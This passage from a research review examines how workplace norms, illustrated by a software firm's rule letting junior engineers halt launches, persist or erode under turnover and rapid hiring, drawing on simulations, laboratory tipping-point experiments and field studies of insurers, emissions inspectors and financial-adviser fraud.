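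Mixing fast and slow learners worked better than having everyone learn at the mixed group's average speed. The slow learners contributed most of the improvement, but the fast learners got most of the benefit because they quickly adopted each change to the code. People therefore have little personal reason to be slow learners, even though their organization benefits from having some.

March then let members leave at random and replaced them with people whose beliefs were random. Turnover always lowered the average knowledge of individuals, since recruits knew less than the people they replaced. Its effect on the code depended on how fast people conformed. With slow socialization, turnover made the code worse, because members left before they had learned much. With fast socialization, a moderate amount of turnover improved the code, because newcomers occasionally knew something it lacked, while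 old-timers mostly knew things it already contained.

Turnover helped more when the right answers changed over time. March gave each answer a 2 percent chance of flipping in every period. Without turnover, the code improved at first and then decayed until it was no better than guessing, because the members all agreed and had nothing left to learn from one another. When each member had a 10 percent chance of leaving per period, the code stayed moderately accurate throughout.

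In the small model, slow learning by newcomers is only a loss. March's result, however, means that the value of s that best preserves a norm also makes it hardest to discover that the norm is mistaken. Selective hiring has the same drawback. March noted that turnover would do much less for exploration if the organization recruited people whose beliefs were already close to its code. A lab that hires only people who agree with how it launches products keeps its launch rule but loses some of its chances to learn that the rule needs revising.

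It is less clear how far this supports mass hiring, because March's organization stays at 50 people and a period has no fixed length. At the doubling firm, one month's hires make up about 6 percent of staff at the end of the month, while one year's hires make up 55 percent at the end of the year. If a period is a month, the firm is within the range where turnover helped, but if it is a year, newcomers are replacing the staff far faster than in March's run with a changing world.

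The assumption that the code learns only from people who know better is also very favorable to the organization. A real firm has to guess who those people are and may listen to whoever is senior or confident. If the code followed the majority of the staff, a large intake could overwrite correct answers as easily as wrong ones. March's recruits also hold independent random beliefs, so their errors tend to cancel out, but engineers hired from the same two or three companies may share errors.

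The model applies only to norms that can be right or wrong. For example, a newcomer may have better evidence than the veterans about whether junior engineers' objections usually point to real faults, which is a factual question. The model applies less well to a norm about how much delay to accept to avoid a small risk, because that is partly a matter of values, and on values the code has no external truth to move toward.

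Several researchers have extended March's simulation. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited* also found that a low level of turnover helped and offset some of the harm from strong socialization. Letting people experiment freely was also very beneficial, up to a point, which suggests that a firm could get new ideas from its existing staff instead of relying on newcomers. Walker (2018), in *Balancing Exploration and Exploitation in Bottom-Up Organizational Learning Contexts*, compared turnover with other ways of exploring, such as individual experiments and dividing the organization into modules. *Corporate Hierarchy and Organizational Learning* applied March's model to a firm with several units, arguing that earlier work had neglected organizational structure and concentrated on what individual hires bring or departures disrupt.

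### Influence through networks

Harrison and Carroll addressed part of the objection about uniform influence well before Takahashi raised it. *The dynamics of cultural influence networks* (Carroll and Harrison 2002) models networks in which every member influences every other, but some ties are stronger than others, and the strength of a tie changes with the cultural similarity of the two people. It compares networks in which initial tie strength was random with networks in which it depended on when people had joined.

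In both cases, the network settled into a steady pattern that survived individual arrivals and departures. As turnover rose, influence based on cohorts strengthened the network and made it less unequal, and Carroll and Harrison concluded that such influence promotes cultural stability. But recruits in the simulation can only have more or less of a single culture, so a cohort can't develop a norm of its own. The result therefore doesn't rule out the risk that a large class of recruits will confirm one another's mistaken ideas about the launch rule.

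Differences between people persist even in small groups. Mäs, Flache and Kitts point out in *Cultural Integration and Differentiation in Groups and Organizations* that everyone in a connected network should eventually be the same if people simply become more like those they have friendly ties with. They therefore studied mechanisms that lead people to differentiate themselves from others as well as to conform. In a firm with large cohorts, newcomers and veterans might keep two norms side by side instead of one group absorbing the other.

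### How far to trust the models

Simulation results can depend on seemingly minor details. Growth, for example, was associated with a strong culture in Takahashi's summary of the 1991 model but with a weaker one in the rebuilt version, largely because of one added link between growth and hiring standards. Such differences show the need for work like *Shape up or ship out*, in which Kitts and Trowbridge (2007) re-examined a model of cultural transmission that combines social influence with turnover, to find out why it behaves as it does and when published conclusions hold.

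Reducing a culture to one score hides conflicts. Suppose veterans accept the launch rule but ignore a norm of answering customers within a day, while newcomers do the opposite. Both groups have absorbed half of the culture and score 0.5, so the model would show no difference between them. March's model avoids this problem by tracking 30 separate beliefs, but its members influence one another only through the code, not directly.

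A firm-wide average also hides differences between teams. If the newcomer shares from the earlier example of uneven growth (25 percent in research and 82 percent in sales) persisted and people learned only from their own team, the small model would predict adherence of 0.81 in research and 0.63 in sales after two years.

The biggest weakness of these models is that modelers mostly choose the settings to see what would happen instead of estimating them from real organizations. Takahashi says outright that the numbers in the rebuilt model have no realistic basis and show only the direction of effects. The small model has the same weakness. If newcomers close between 40 and 80 percent of the gap in a year, adherence after two years could be anywhere from 0.62 to 0.80.

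A firm could narrow that range at fairly low cost by asking new hires in their first week whether a junior colleague should be able to stop a launch, then asking them and their veteran colleagues the same question a year later. If newcomers had moved from 0.4 to 0.7 while veterans stayed at 0.9, s would be 0.6. If the veterans had slipped to 0.8, the firm would know that newcomers and veterans were influencing each other. Email records like those Srivastava and colleagues analyzed could add rough monthly detail.

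Even an accurate measure of average adherence wouldn't show whether the norm still works, because that also depends on how many people must support an objection. Suppose five people discuss a junior engineer's objection to a launch, and each independently supports the objection with a probability equal to the firm's average adherence. If one supporter is enough to stop the launch, the fall in adherence from 0.9 to 0.7 hardly matters, because the chance of at least one supporter stays above 99 percent. If all five have to agree, the chance of stopping the launch drops from 59 percent to 17 percent.

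People in a real meeting watch one another rather than deciding independently, so someone who would have backed the engineer may stay silent after seeing that nobody else will. In the small model, support for a norm falls by the same proportion every year, whether nine in ten people support it or five in ten. A group whose members wait for one another to act could instead keep its norm for a long time and then abandon it abruptly once support falls below a threshold.

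## Experiments on replacing members and tipping a norm

A growing firm changes its products, managers and offices along with its staff, so outsiders can rarely tell why a norm disappeared, or whether it did so gradually or suddenly. In a laboratory, experimenters can change a group's members and keep everything else the same. Some have introduced a norm in a small group and replaced its members one by one to see how long the norm lasts. Others have let a group settle on a convention and then added people who refuse to follow it.

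### A false norm about a light

A still point of light in a dark room seems to move, and nobody can tell how far. Muzafer Sherif's *An Experimental Approach to the Study of Attitudes* (1937) describes how people estimate the distance. Someone judging alone settles on a personal range of estimates, while people who first judge together settle on a range specific to their group and keep to it when they later judge alone.

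Jacobs and Campbell (1961), in *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition Through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture*, used the light to establish a norm they knew was false. People judging alone said the light moved roughly four inches. In the experimental groups, all but one of the first members were confederates who secretly worked for the experimenters and said it moved about 15 inches. After each set of judgments, counted as one generation, a new person replaced one member. The confederates left first, then the ordinary participants who had sat with them.

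Newcomers largely went along with the inflated estimates, which then shrank from one generation to the next. Traces of the false norm lasted four or five generations after the last confederate left. In a group of four, the three members remaining at that point had heard a confederate, and all three would be gone after three more replacements. The norm therefore reached people who had learned it only secondhand, but perhaps only for a generation or two.

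The decline looks like the small model of drift, in which each intake learns most of a norm but not all of it. But seeing the light also drew every newcomer's estimates back toward four inches. An engineer sees nothing at a launch that contradicts the launch rule so directly, although habits from an earlier job might have a similar effect. In another respect the experiment favored the norm, because each newcomer to a group of four joined three people who already followed it.

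Following the false norm took no extra effort. Weick and Gilfillan (1971), in *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, tested whether groups also keep a practice that makes their work harder. In each group, three people chose numbers without talking and tried to make them add up to a target. The experimenters taught the founders of some groups an easy strategy and those of others a difficult one that worked equally well. As newcomers replaced existing members, groups kept passing on the easy strategy but dropped the difficult one within a few generations.

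Newcomers apparently accept an arbitrary practice if it gives them no reason to look for another. The launch rule gives them a reason because it delays products. An engineer who knows that an objection once caught a serious fault may think the delay worthwhile, while one who has seen only delays may not. Players in the number game also saw a result every round, whereas a rule against rare disasters can go a year without visibly helping anyone.

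### Adding an office and a title

Lynne Zucker's *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977) used the moving light again but varied how the experimenters described the setting. Some participants simply judged the light alongside another person. Others heard that they were joining an organization whose members came and went. A third group also heard that the organization's longest-serving member held the office of Light Operator.

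A confederate again started with an inflated estimate, which participants passed on from one to the next. The estimate faded most between people who saw each other only as individuals, less in the organization, and least when the person stating it held the title. Participants in this last condition also changed their judgment less when someone later tried to influence it.

Zucker (1987) later named two things that make a practice institutional. People experience it as a rule that exists outside themselves, and it is part of a formal structure that does not depend on particular people or situations. Creating a title is an easy way to provide the second. The software firm could create a post of launch reviewer and pass it on every few months, so that others could still stop a launch after the engineers who first had that authority left. But the title in Zucker's experiment preserved a false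 number, and if the first launch reviewers approve everything, a title could preserve that habit too.

A norm can also change as people retell it. *Norms emerge through iterated learning* (2025) reports studies in which people passed short texts along chains of four. One text, about an imaginary island, explained that purple berries were poisonous to yellow creatures called Glerks. The first study used five such texts, with 90 participants in each generation for each text, and ended with 368 complete chains. The starting texts described dangers, but new norms emerged as people retold them. A story about a junior engineer who stopped a launch over a security fault could change similarly, until newcomers are told that only security faults justify an objection.

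### Growing a group without losing cooperation

Replacement experiments keep a group the same size, so they are closer to a firm with high attrition than to one that is expanding. Weber (2006), in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, enlarged the groups instead. The players had a task in which one careless person spoils everyone's effort. In each round, every member privately chose a whole number from 1 to 7, and earned:

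payoff in dollars = 0.20 + 0.20 × (lowest choice in the group) − 0.10 × (own choice)

If everyone chooses 7, each player earns 90 cents. A player who chooses 7 while someone else chooses 1 loses 30 cents, and would have done better by also choosing 1. Everyone therefore wants the whole group to choose 7, but choosing it makes sense only if a player trusts all the others to do the same. Safety checks before a launch can work like this if a single skipped check lets a fault through.

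In earlier experiments with this game, 86 percent of pairs had reached 7 by the fifth round, but only 18 percent of groups of three had. All seven groups of 14 to 16 people had fallen to 1. Weber suspected that some large groups succeed outside the laboratory because they start small and add newcomers to a group that already works well.

To test this, Weber started with pairs and added people, almost always one at a time, until each group had 12 members. In nine sessions, newcomers had seen the lowest choice in every earlier round, and everyone knew this. In three other sessions, newcomers waited in another room and learned nothing about earlier rounds. Five comparison groups had 12 members from the start. The table gives the lowest choice in each group's fourth round at full size.

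| Type of group | Lowest choice in each group |
| --- | --- |
| 12 members from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 4 |
| Grown, newcomers knew the history | 1, 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 5, 7, 7 |
| Grown, newcomers did not know it | 1, 1, 1 |

Three of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the history kept choosing 7 as they grew from two members to 12. Ten of the 12 members in each group had arrived after the norm formed, so a norm can survive when its founders become a small minority. Each newcomer had time to join in before the next one came, and after the first few arrivals, people who chose 7 heavily outnumbered each new member.

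The three groups whose newcomers did not know the group's history grew just as slowly as the groups with informed newcomers, but all three had collapsed to 1 by the time they reached eight members. In each of them, at least six of the ten newcomers chose a number below 7 in their first round. The existing members knew that the newcomers were uninformed, which gave them a reason to lower their own choices too. A firm may therefore gain more from telling newcomers about a stopped launch when veterans are present, because the veterans then know what the newcomers know.

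The evidence that history helped is not strong. Four of the nine groups that had it still ended at 1, and if each session counts as one observation, chance would produce differences this large about 7 to 10 percent of the time. The sessions also didn't compare fast growth with slow growth. The best evidence on speed comes from another experiment that Weber describes, in which a participant acting as manager decided when to add people. All four managers grew their groups too quickly at first and saw cooperation drop. Two started again more slowly, and their groups reached 12 members with lowest choices of 6 and 7.

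Members of one group came to expect the lowest choice to fall by one whenever somebody joined. Several then lowered their own choices in advance, which helped make it fall. Veterans who are sure that hiring will ruin a firm's culture could likewise help to ruin it, for instance by no longer raising concerns that they assume new staff will ignore.

### A committed minority against a settled convention

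In Weber's groups, newcomers' only reason to choose low numbers was doubt that the others would choose high ones. Experienced hires, however, may arrive with a rival practice and keep using it. The tipping share is the fraction of a group that must hold to a new norm before the rest switch to it, and the best-known estimate is 25 percent.

That estimate comes from Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*. They recruited 194 people online for ten groups of 20 to 30. In every round, random pairs of members looked at a picture of a face, and each member typed a name for it. A pair earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Members saw only what they and their partner had typed, but every group soon agreed on one name. Confederates then began using a different name and never gave it up.

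The largest minority that failed made up 21 percent of its group. In the five groups with minorities below 25 percent, an average of only 6 percent of the other members were using the new name at the end. The other five groups had minorities of 25 to 31 percent, and in each of them most members switched. In one pair of groups, the minority that succeeded had only one more confederate than the minority that failed. Medical Brief reports that doubling and even tripling the pay for keeping to the old convention did not preserve it.

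A simplified version of the researchers' model shows how a quarter can be enough. Suppose that a fraction m of the group always uses the new name, and that everybody else uses whichever name was more common in their last 12 encounters. If x is the fraction of the whole group now using the new name, then:

next x = m + (1 − m) × F(x)

F(x) is the chance that the new name made up most of a person's last 12 encounters, with ties settled by a coin toss. If m is 0.20, a few people switch because they happen to meet several confederates in a row, but x levels off at about 0.21. If m is 0.25, the first few people to switch lead a few more to do so, and x keeps rising until everyone has switched. The threshold for m is about 24 percent, close to the 24.3 percent that Centola and colleagues' own model gives for large groups.

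The tipping share depends on how much people remember. In the simplified model, it is about 17 percent if people go by their last five encounters and 39 percent if they go by their last 100. A veteran who has seen 100 launches should therefore be harder to sway than an engineer who has seen five. If firms work like this, replacing veterans with newcomers makes any settled norm easier to overturn, even when the newcomers have no views of their own.

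If 20 percent of the group would never give up the old name, the minority needed to tip the norm rises only from 24 to about 27 percent. Centola and colleagues likewise found in simulations that a bias toward the established convention raised the required minority only slightly.

They also cautioned that they did not expect 25 percent to be universal. These groups tipped somewhere between 21 and 25 percent, in a game where the two names were equally good and only a match was at stake.

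### How incentives move the threshold

People often prefer one norm to another, and may be worse off for acting on that preference. Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, built both into a game that 1,020 students played in 54 groups, most with 20 members.

In each round, players met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, and blue became the norm in every group. Then players' preferences changed, one person at a time, until everyone would have earned more from green. Players who failed to match their partner paid a penalty that grew with the share of the group choosing the other color, so the first people to try green paid the most. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the changing preferences could stand for new information, a new generation or migration. Hiring resembles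 migration, except that in the game the existing members' preferences changed too.

Their model has no permanently committed minority. It calculates how many people must have abandoned the norm before an ordinary member gains by following them:

threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (benefit of the new norm ÷ maximum penalty)

Suppose an engineer would rather ship on time than delay over a junior colleague's concern. If the engineer gains 1 from ignoring the concern and loses 5 from the worst disapproval by colleagues, the threshold is 40 percent. If the loss is only 2, the threshold is 25 percent. A large intake could weaken disapproval and so lower the threshold before any newcomer argues against the rule, because newcomers don't know that they are supposed to disapprove.

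The researchers varied the threshold and, in five further versions, kept it at 43 percent and changed something else.

| Version of the game | Threshold | Groups that switched to green |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower penalty | 23 percent | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit | 30 percent | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43 percent | 0 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40 percent on average | 1 of 6 |
| Baseline with a poll of preferences | 43 percent | 5 of 6 |
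| Baseline with public information about preferences | 43 percent | 4 of 6 |
| Baseline with fewer members | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with rewards for those who switch early | 43 percent | 3 of 6 |
| Baseline with faster feedback | 43 percent | 1 of 6 |

The model predicted that groups would switch to green if the threshold was below about 35 percent and would otherwise stay with blue, which was correct for 23 of the 24 groups in the first four rows. Groups in the baseline version stayed with blue even after every member would have been better off with green, and groups that could choose their own penalties tended to raise them. A norm can therefore persist even when nobody supports it. A firm whose newcomers dislike the launch rule may keep following it for some time, and a firm that has lost the rule may not restore it even if everybody wants it back.

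The poll was the most effective of the changes that did not alter the threshold, because it showed members that others would probably switch too. A firm that surveyed its staff about the launch rule and published the answers could trigger the change it was trying to measure. By contrast, Gërxhani and Bruggeman (2015), in *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms*, found that a lag between supporting a change and seeing it happen helped keep unpopular norms in place, even when people could discuss the matter.

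The thresholds of 23 to 43 percent and Centola's 25 percent measure different things. The thresholds are the share of a group using the new norm at which an ordinary player does equally well with either norm. When neither norm is better, as in the naming game, the formula puts that share at 50 percent. Centola's 25 percent is the size of a committed minority that can get a group to that point, because it wins a few converts who then help to win others. Andreoni and colleagues report that their model correctly predicted the outcome in all of Centola's groups.

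### Newer estimates

Recent work gives a wider range for the share of people needed to tip a norm. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) describes 20 to 30 percent as typical in Centola's studies, but notes that the figure depends on social structure and how people think. *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which the required share ranges from a small minority to almost half, depending on the model's settings.

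The tipping threshold can also depend on the direction of change. *Indirect tipping* (2026) estimated thresholds for populations of AI agents and found one pair of conventions in which a committed minority of 3 percent could tip the group one way, while tipping it back took more than 63 percent. The threshold therefore depends on both the current convention and the one replacing it, so a norm that resists one alternative may easily give way to another.

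The experiment in *Contagion and escalation of rule violations* also found an asymmetry. Participants who saw others break a rule became much more likely to break it, while seeing others follow it had little effect. The pattern was stronger when participants felt closer to the people they observed. If people respond to the launch rule in the same way, a team that ships over an objection will weaken the rule more than a team that waits will strengthen it, and the 25 percent estimate for destroying the rule could be too high.

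### Whether 25 percent applies to new hires

Newcomers make up 55 percent of a firm that doubles in size with 10 percent attrition, more than twice the share that Centola's confederates needed to tip a norm. The old norms may still survive, because the confederates all used the same name and never gave it up, whereas most new hires want to fit in, and people from 20 employers will have several ideas about who may stop a launch.

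A more careful calculation includes only the newcomers who hold the same alternative norm and will keep acting on it whatever their colleagues do. If they must make up 25 percent of the group, the fraction of newcomers who must be committed in this way is 25 percent divided by newcomers' share of the group.

| Newcomer share | Newcomers who must share one alternative and never give it up |
| --- | --- |
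| 25 percent (the research team in the earlier example) | 100 percent |
| 55 percent (the whole firm) | 45 percent |
| 67 percent (a firm that triples without attrition) | 37 percent |
| 82 percent (the sales team) | 30 percent |

These conditions are hard to meet. Even if half of the doubling firm's newcomers came from one company with one launch practice, and half of that group never adapted, the committed group would be only 14 percent of the staff.

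However, Centola's confederates faced a group in which everyone else already agreed. In a fast-growing firm, the old norm may lose much of its support on the day the newcomers arrive, and a rival norm then needs far less commitment to replace it. In the simplified model, if nobody is committed and everyone goes by what they have seen since the intake, whichever practice starts with a majority tends to take over.

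Suppose again that 90 percent of veterans and 30 percent of newcomers accept the launch rule. After the firm doubles, 43 percent of staff reject the rule, so the rule should recover. In the sales team, where 82 percent are newcomers, 59 percent reject it. If those who reject it all think that only directors may stop a launch, that practice should replace the rule there, even though none of them would fight for it.

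If the 59 percent are instead split evenly among three practices, each has about 20 percent support, and the old rule is still the most common at 41 percent. Hiring from many employers can therefore protect a norm, even if few of the newcomers arrive believing in it. Hiring a bloc from one employer, as OpenAI has done from Meta, removes some of that protection. The bloc's members can weaken the norm without planning to, just by doing what they did before and recognizing it when a former colleague does the same.

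Where a firm places newcomers also matters. If 200 of a firm's 2,000 people came from the same company, they are 10 percent of the staff, but if 100 of them work in a division of 300, they are a third of that division. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering* cites an earlier experiment by Centola, in which a health behavior spread better through tightly knit clusters than through random networks because people in clusters got the same signal from several contacts. Spreading the 200 across the firm would give each of them less support for the old employer's habits.

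Newcomers to a firm also lack the anonymity of Centola's confederates. Players in the naming game could not tell who was new or how many people were using the other name. Colleagues at a firm know who arrived last month. They may ignore a newcomer's suggestion for that reason, or give it extra weight because the newcomer ran launches at a famous company.

### When a minority gets a hearing

Centola said in Research Live's *Tip the balance* that the naming experiment grew out of Rosabeth Moss Kanter's idea that women could overturn sexist norms in corporations once there were enough of them. But Kanter's argument in *Some Effects of Proportions on Group Life* (1977) was about how a group treats a small minority within it.

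Kanter studied women in the sales force of a large industrial company, where almost all their colleagues were men. She called a group skewed when the minority makes up no more than perhaps 15 percent of it, and called the few minority members tokens. Colleagues watch tokens closely, exaggerate their differences from everyone else and see them as examples of a type. In a tilted group, where the minority is around 35 percent, its members can become allies, form coalitions and affect the group's culture. Beyond about 40 percent, the group is balanced.

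These figures were rough markers, not estimates of a tipping point. But Kanter's account describes how colleagues' reactions change with the size of the minority, which the naming game leaves out. If only one engineer in a team of ten comes from a particular company and questions the launch rule, the others can attribute the objection to how people think at that company. Four such engineers can back one another up in the meeting, and their argument is harder to dismiss as a personal quirk.

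If a team grows fast enough, its veterans become tokens. The 90 veterans in the sales team of 500 make up 18 percent, just above the upper limit for the minority in Kanter's skewed groups. When one of them defends the launch rule, newcomers may see that person as an old-timer who misses the early days.

Kanter's study of saleswomen in a company run by men applies only partly to new hires, because being new, unlike being a woman, is temporary. Status also matters, not just numbers. Christine Williams (1992), in *The Glass Escalator*, found that men in female-dominated occupations such as nursing often had advantages in promotion despite being rare. A single director hired from a leading technology company may likewise have far more influence than being a token would suggest.

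In *Minority influence in work teams* (2004), Choi and Levine studied what makes a team listen to a newcomer. Small teams worked on a simulated air-surveillance task, using a strategy they had either chosen or been assigned. The experimenters told some teams that they had done well and others that they had failed. A confederate then replaced one member of each team and proposed a different strategy. Teams were more willing to adopt it if they had been told they failed and if their old strategy had been assigned to them.

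A shared identity also helps newcomers change how a group works. Kane, Argote and Levine (2005), in *Knowledge transfer between groups via personnel rotation*, moved members between groups that were folding paper boats. Groups that felt they belonged to the same larger unit as the newcomer were more likely to adopt the newcomer's method when it was better than theirs. Groups without that feeling tended to ignore even a better method. A good welcome may therefore make newcomers more influential as well as more loyal, which helps or harms the firm depending on whether they are right.

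These experiments used small teams of strangers and a task with clear results. Each team got only one newcomer, so they don't show what happens when half the team is new. They do suggest that a newcomer can change a norm most easily when the team didn't choose it and has just failed while following it. The founders of the software firm chose the launch rule themselves, and as long as launches go well they have little reason to listen to an engineer who wants to drop it. A team hired last spring didn't choose the rule, and if it loses a customer because of a delayed launch, one confident newcomer with a different approach may be enough to change its mind.

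## What employees carry over from previous employers

In the small model of drift, recruits arrive with an adherence of 0.4 to the launch rule and close 60 percent of the gap between them and their colleagues within a year. Both numbers depend partly on carry-over, the habits and norms that employees bring from a previous employer and keep using. An engineer who has only seen directors stop a launch will probably start with lower adherence than one whose last firm let anyone stop one, and may be slower to change. Researchers have rarely measured carried norms directly, so most of the evidence comes from job ratings, employee reviews, inspection records and customer complaints.

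### Old habits at an insurance company

Managers at a large American insurer complained that their hires from competitors were the least successful. In *Unpacking Prior Experience*, Dokko, Wilk and Rothbard (2008) used the company's personnel files to investigate this complaint.

The insurer, referred to as InsurCo, charged high prices and expected its staff to give excellent service. Claims adjusters at other insurers commonly haggle with customers over settlements. Haggling broke InsurCo's norms, but an adjuster who had done it for years might see it as part of being good at the job. When a customer told one adjuster hired from a competitor that an appraiser was late, the adjuster gave the customer the appraiser's phone number. A manager thought the adjuster should have called the appraiser and complained.

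Dokko and colleagues counted the months each employee had spent in the same occupation elsewhere, and compared two of InsurCo's ratings. One was a yearly assessment of 11 kinds of knowledge and skill. The other was the performance review, which affected pay and judged how well the person had done the job. The sample had 197 employees, nearly all of them claims adjusters. Data on unsuccessful applicants helped correct for InsurCo's choice of whom to hire.

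Experienced people had more skill, and skilled people performed better. But among people with the same skill rating, those with more experience elsewhere performed worse. An employee with five years in the occupation scored an estimated quarter of a point lower, on a six-point scale, than an equally skilled colleague with none. For someone with average tenure at InsurCo, the benefit of extra skill roughly offset this negative effect of experience. This may help explain why Chad Van Iddekinge, in Florida State University's *Work experience poor predictor of future job performance* (2019), reports only a very small relationship between previous experience and performance in a new organization.

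Several findings suggest that old habits were responsible. Experience in unrelated occupations did no harm, and frequent job changes did not explain the result. Related experience did less harm to employees whose supervisors considered them adaptable, and none to those with the highest adaptability score. It also did less harm to people who felt they fitted in with InsurCo's culture.

Dokko and colleagues expected the drawback of prior experience to shrink the longer people stayed, but found no sign that it did. The skill advantage did shrink, because people without experience caught up. Together, the two estimates suggest that an experienced hire starts ahead of an inexperienced one and falls slightly behind after roughly three years.

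However, Dokko and colleagues inferred employees' habits from the difference between two ratings rather than observing them directly. Employees with long service at InsurCo also performed worse at a given level of skill, which habits from other employers can't explain. The researchers suspect a separate cause, such as burnout, because adaptability and cultural fit didn't change the effect of long service.

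They also suggest that managers and professionals may suffer less from old habits because they have more control over their working environment. This would help managers' ratings but could harm the firm's norms. For example, a director used to deciding launches alone can avoid a clash by getting the team to work that way too.

### Founders and the firms they left

Founders have more control than any director, so carry-over should be easiest to see in start-ups. Ahn and Greve (2025), in *Cultural Spawning*, compared American technology start-ups with the companies their founders had left. They took the start-ups from Crunchbase, a business database, and used software to identify elements of each company's culture from the language of employee reviews on Glassdoor.

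The start-ups had taken on elements of the parent company's culture. Ahn and Greve predicted that they would take on more of it when the founder had worked at the parent for longer, when the parent's culture was internally coherent, and when it was unusual. In their results, they emphasized coherence and unusualness. A founder from a company where every team let junior staff stop a launch would therefore be more likely to reproduce the rule than one from a company where each team did something different.

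Employee reviews have an advantage over interviews with founders, who may describe the culture they hoped to create. But the employees who post reviews may not be typical, and a resemblance between a founder's old and new companies doesn't show that the founder alone carried the culture over, because founders often hire former colleagues who bring the same habits.

*Falling Not Far from the Tree* examined work practices instead of culture and found a modest resemblance. Start-ups' practices overlapped almost 10 percent more with those of the founder's old employer than with those of other established firms. Founders were more likely to transfer practices that suited a start-up and were clearly defined. This suggests that informal norms carry over less than procedures do. A founder can easily copy a launch checklist, but may not know what made junior engineers at the old firm willing to object.

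In *Agreeing to Be Different*, Ahn proposes that co-founders from culturally different employers settle their disagreements by adopting whatever is already taken for granted, especially if they have similar power. This complicates the earlier argument that hiring from many employers protects a norm by splitting the opposition. Recruits from 20 companies may run launch meetings differently but all assume that senior people decide. If so, they would act as one bloc on who decides, which is the question that matters for the launch rule.

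Ordinary recruits join a firm that already has a culture, and evidence from established companies suggests that culture is hard to change. Li, Liu and colleagues found in *Set in Stone* that firms with strong cultures tended to keep them over the following decade, while firms with weak cultures tended to stay weak. Lasting differences between firms, which the researchers trace to the period around the firms' founding, accounted for most of the variation. A typical firm replaces many of its employees in ten years, so normal hiring apparently doesn't bring in enough norms from previous employers to remake a culture. But a firm that replaces 10 percent of its staff in a year gives newcomers far more time to adapt than one that doubles its staff.

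### Inspectors who changed workplaces

The best way to separate a person's habits from a workplace's norms is to observe the same person in two workplaces. *Ethical Spillovers in Firms* (Pierce and Snyder, 2008) does this with vehicle emissions inspectors in a northern American state. A private garage has a reason to pass a polluting car, because the owner is then more likely to come back. To pass one, an inspector can temporarily adjust the engine or even test a different car.

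Pierce and Snyder had records of more than three million tests from 2003 and 2004, including who carried out each one and where. They identified 1,104 inspectors who had worked at more than one site. For each of them, they measured a site's leniency using only the tests by other inspectors there, adjusted for the cars' age, model, mileage and other factors. They checked whether an inspector passed more cars at a lenient site than at a strict one.

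Inspectors' pass rates changed when they moved, but by much less than the difference between the sites. For inspectors who changed jobs, the table shows how many percentage points their pass rates rose after a move to a site whose pass rate was 10 points higher.

| Group | Rise in the inspector's own pass rate |
| --- | --- |
| All inspectors who moved | 2.0 |
| Sites with up to 1,000 tests in two years | 1.2 |
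| Sites with more than 1,000 tests | 4.0 |
| Inspectors with up to 1,000 tests in two years | 3.6 |
| Inspectors with more than 1,000 tests | 1.0 |

On average, inspectors moved about a fifth of the way toward the new site's norm, and about two fifths at large sites. Pierce and Snyder suggest that large sites may have more formal rules, or more colleagues who can see what an inspector is doing. Inspectors who did the most tests changed least, perhaps because their habits were more settled.

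Not all of the remaining four fifths is carried over from an employer. The method combines everything constant about a person into one figure, so an inspector who passes dirty cars everywhere may have learned to do so at an earlier garage or may always have thought the emissions rules were silly. Errors in measuring a site's leniency could also make inspectors look less adaptable than they are, but Pierce and Snyder note that inspectors may influence their colleagues, which would make them look more adaptable.

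Inspectors were already as close to the new site's norm in their first month as they were later, so Pierce and Snyder think the inspectors were mostly responding to the workplace without changing their beliefs. The insurance study also found no gradual improvement, since old habits hurt long-serving employees as much as recent hires. If both results hold more widely, a newcomer who hasn't adopted a norm in the first few months may not do so later without some further push. The small model similarly assumes that newcomers learn only in their first year.

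These results also suggest that the model's 60 percent may be too high. If newcomers close 20 percent of the gap, adherence falls from 0.9 to 0.68 after one year and 0.56 after two. If they close 40 percent, as at the large sites, it falls to 0.74 and then 0.62. The comparison is rough because the inspectors' figure is a share of the difference between two sites, while the model's is a share of the difference between newcomers and their colleagues.

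Pierce and Snyder couldn't tell whether inspectors were following norms or responding to financial incentives. A garage that depends on repeat customers may reward leniency even if no colleague approves of it. In a study of 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 sites, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found that inspections were more lenient where competition was greater. Similarly, if a software firm ties bonuses to shipping dates, newcomers and veterans may both stop raising concerns, whatever norms they learned elsewhere.

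### How misconduct spreads between colleagues

Newcomers who keep their old habits may also pass them on. In *Is Fraud Contagious?*, Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2018) studied this among American financial advisers, whose employment histories and misconduct records are available from regulators. An earlier version of the paper (2015) begins with Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm that became notorious for fraud before it was expelled from the industry. Many of its advisers found jobs elsewhere, and their new colleagues soon began committing similar frauds. FINRA, the industry's regulator, now places extra requirements on firms that employ a significant number of people from disciplined firms.

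The Stratton Oakmont case doesn't prove that the advisers corrupted anyone. Dishonest people may choose to work together, which Gerken calls the "birds of a feather" explanation in the University of Kentucky's *Gatton prof finds financial fraud can be contagious*. Or colleagues may behave alike because they share a boss, bonus scheme or clients.

Mergers let researchers separate these explanations. Dimmock and colleagues give the example of two firms that each have branches in Boston and Chicago. One firm buys the other and combines the branches in each city. Suppose some of the buyer's Boston advisers have a record of fraud and no one else at either firm does. The acquired firm's Boston advisers now work with people who have committed fraud, and its Chicago advisers don't. If the acquired firm's Boston advisers then commit more fraud than its Chicago advisers, their new colleagues are a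 likely reason.

The Boston advisers did not choose these colleagues. The Boston and Chicago advisers belonged to the same firm and went through the same merger, so the two firms' reasons for merging cannot explain the difference between the two groups. This matters because Tookes and Yimfor found that advisory firms tended to buy others with similar levels of misconduct.

The comparison could still mislead if something about Boston encouraged fraud at both firms' branches there. Dimmock and colleagues therefore also compared branches of the same firm in the same county, and the effect remained. It also remained when they excluded supervisors. They then randomly reassigned advisers to branches within their firms 5,000 times, and the largest effect in any trial was less than half the size of the real one.

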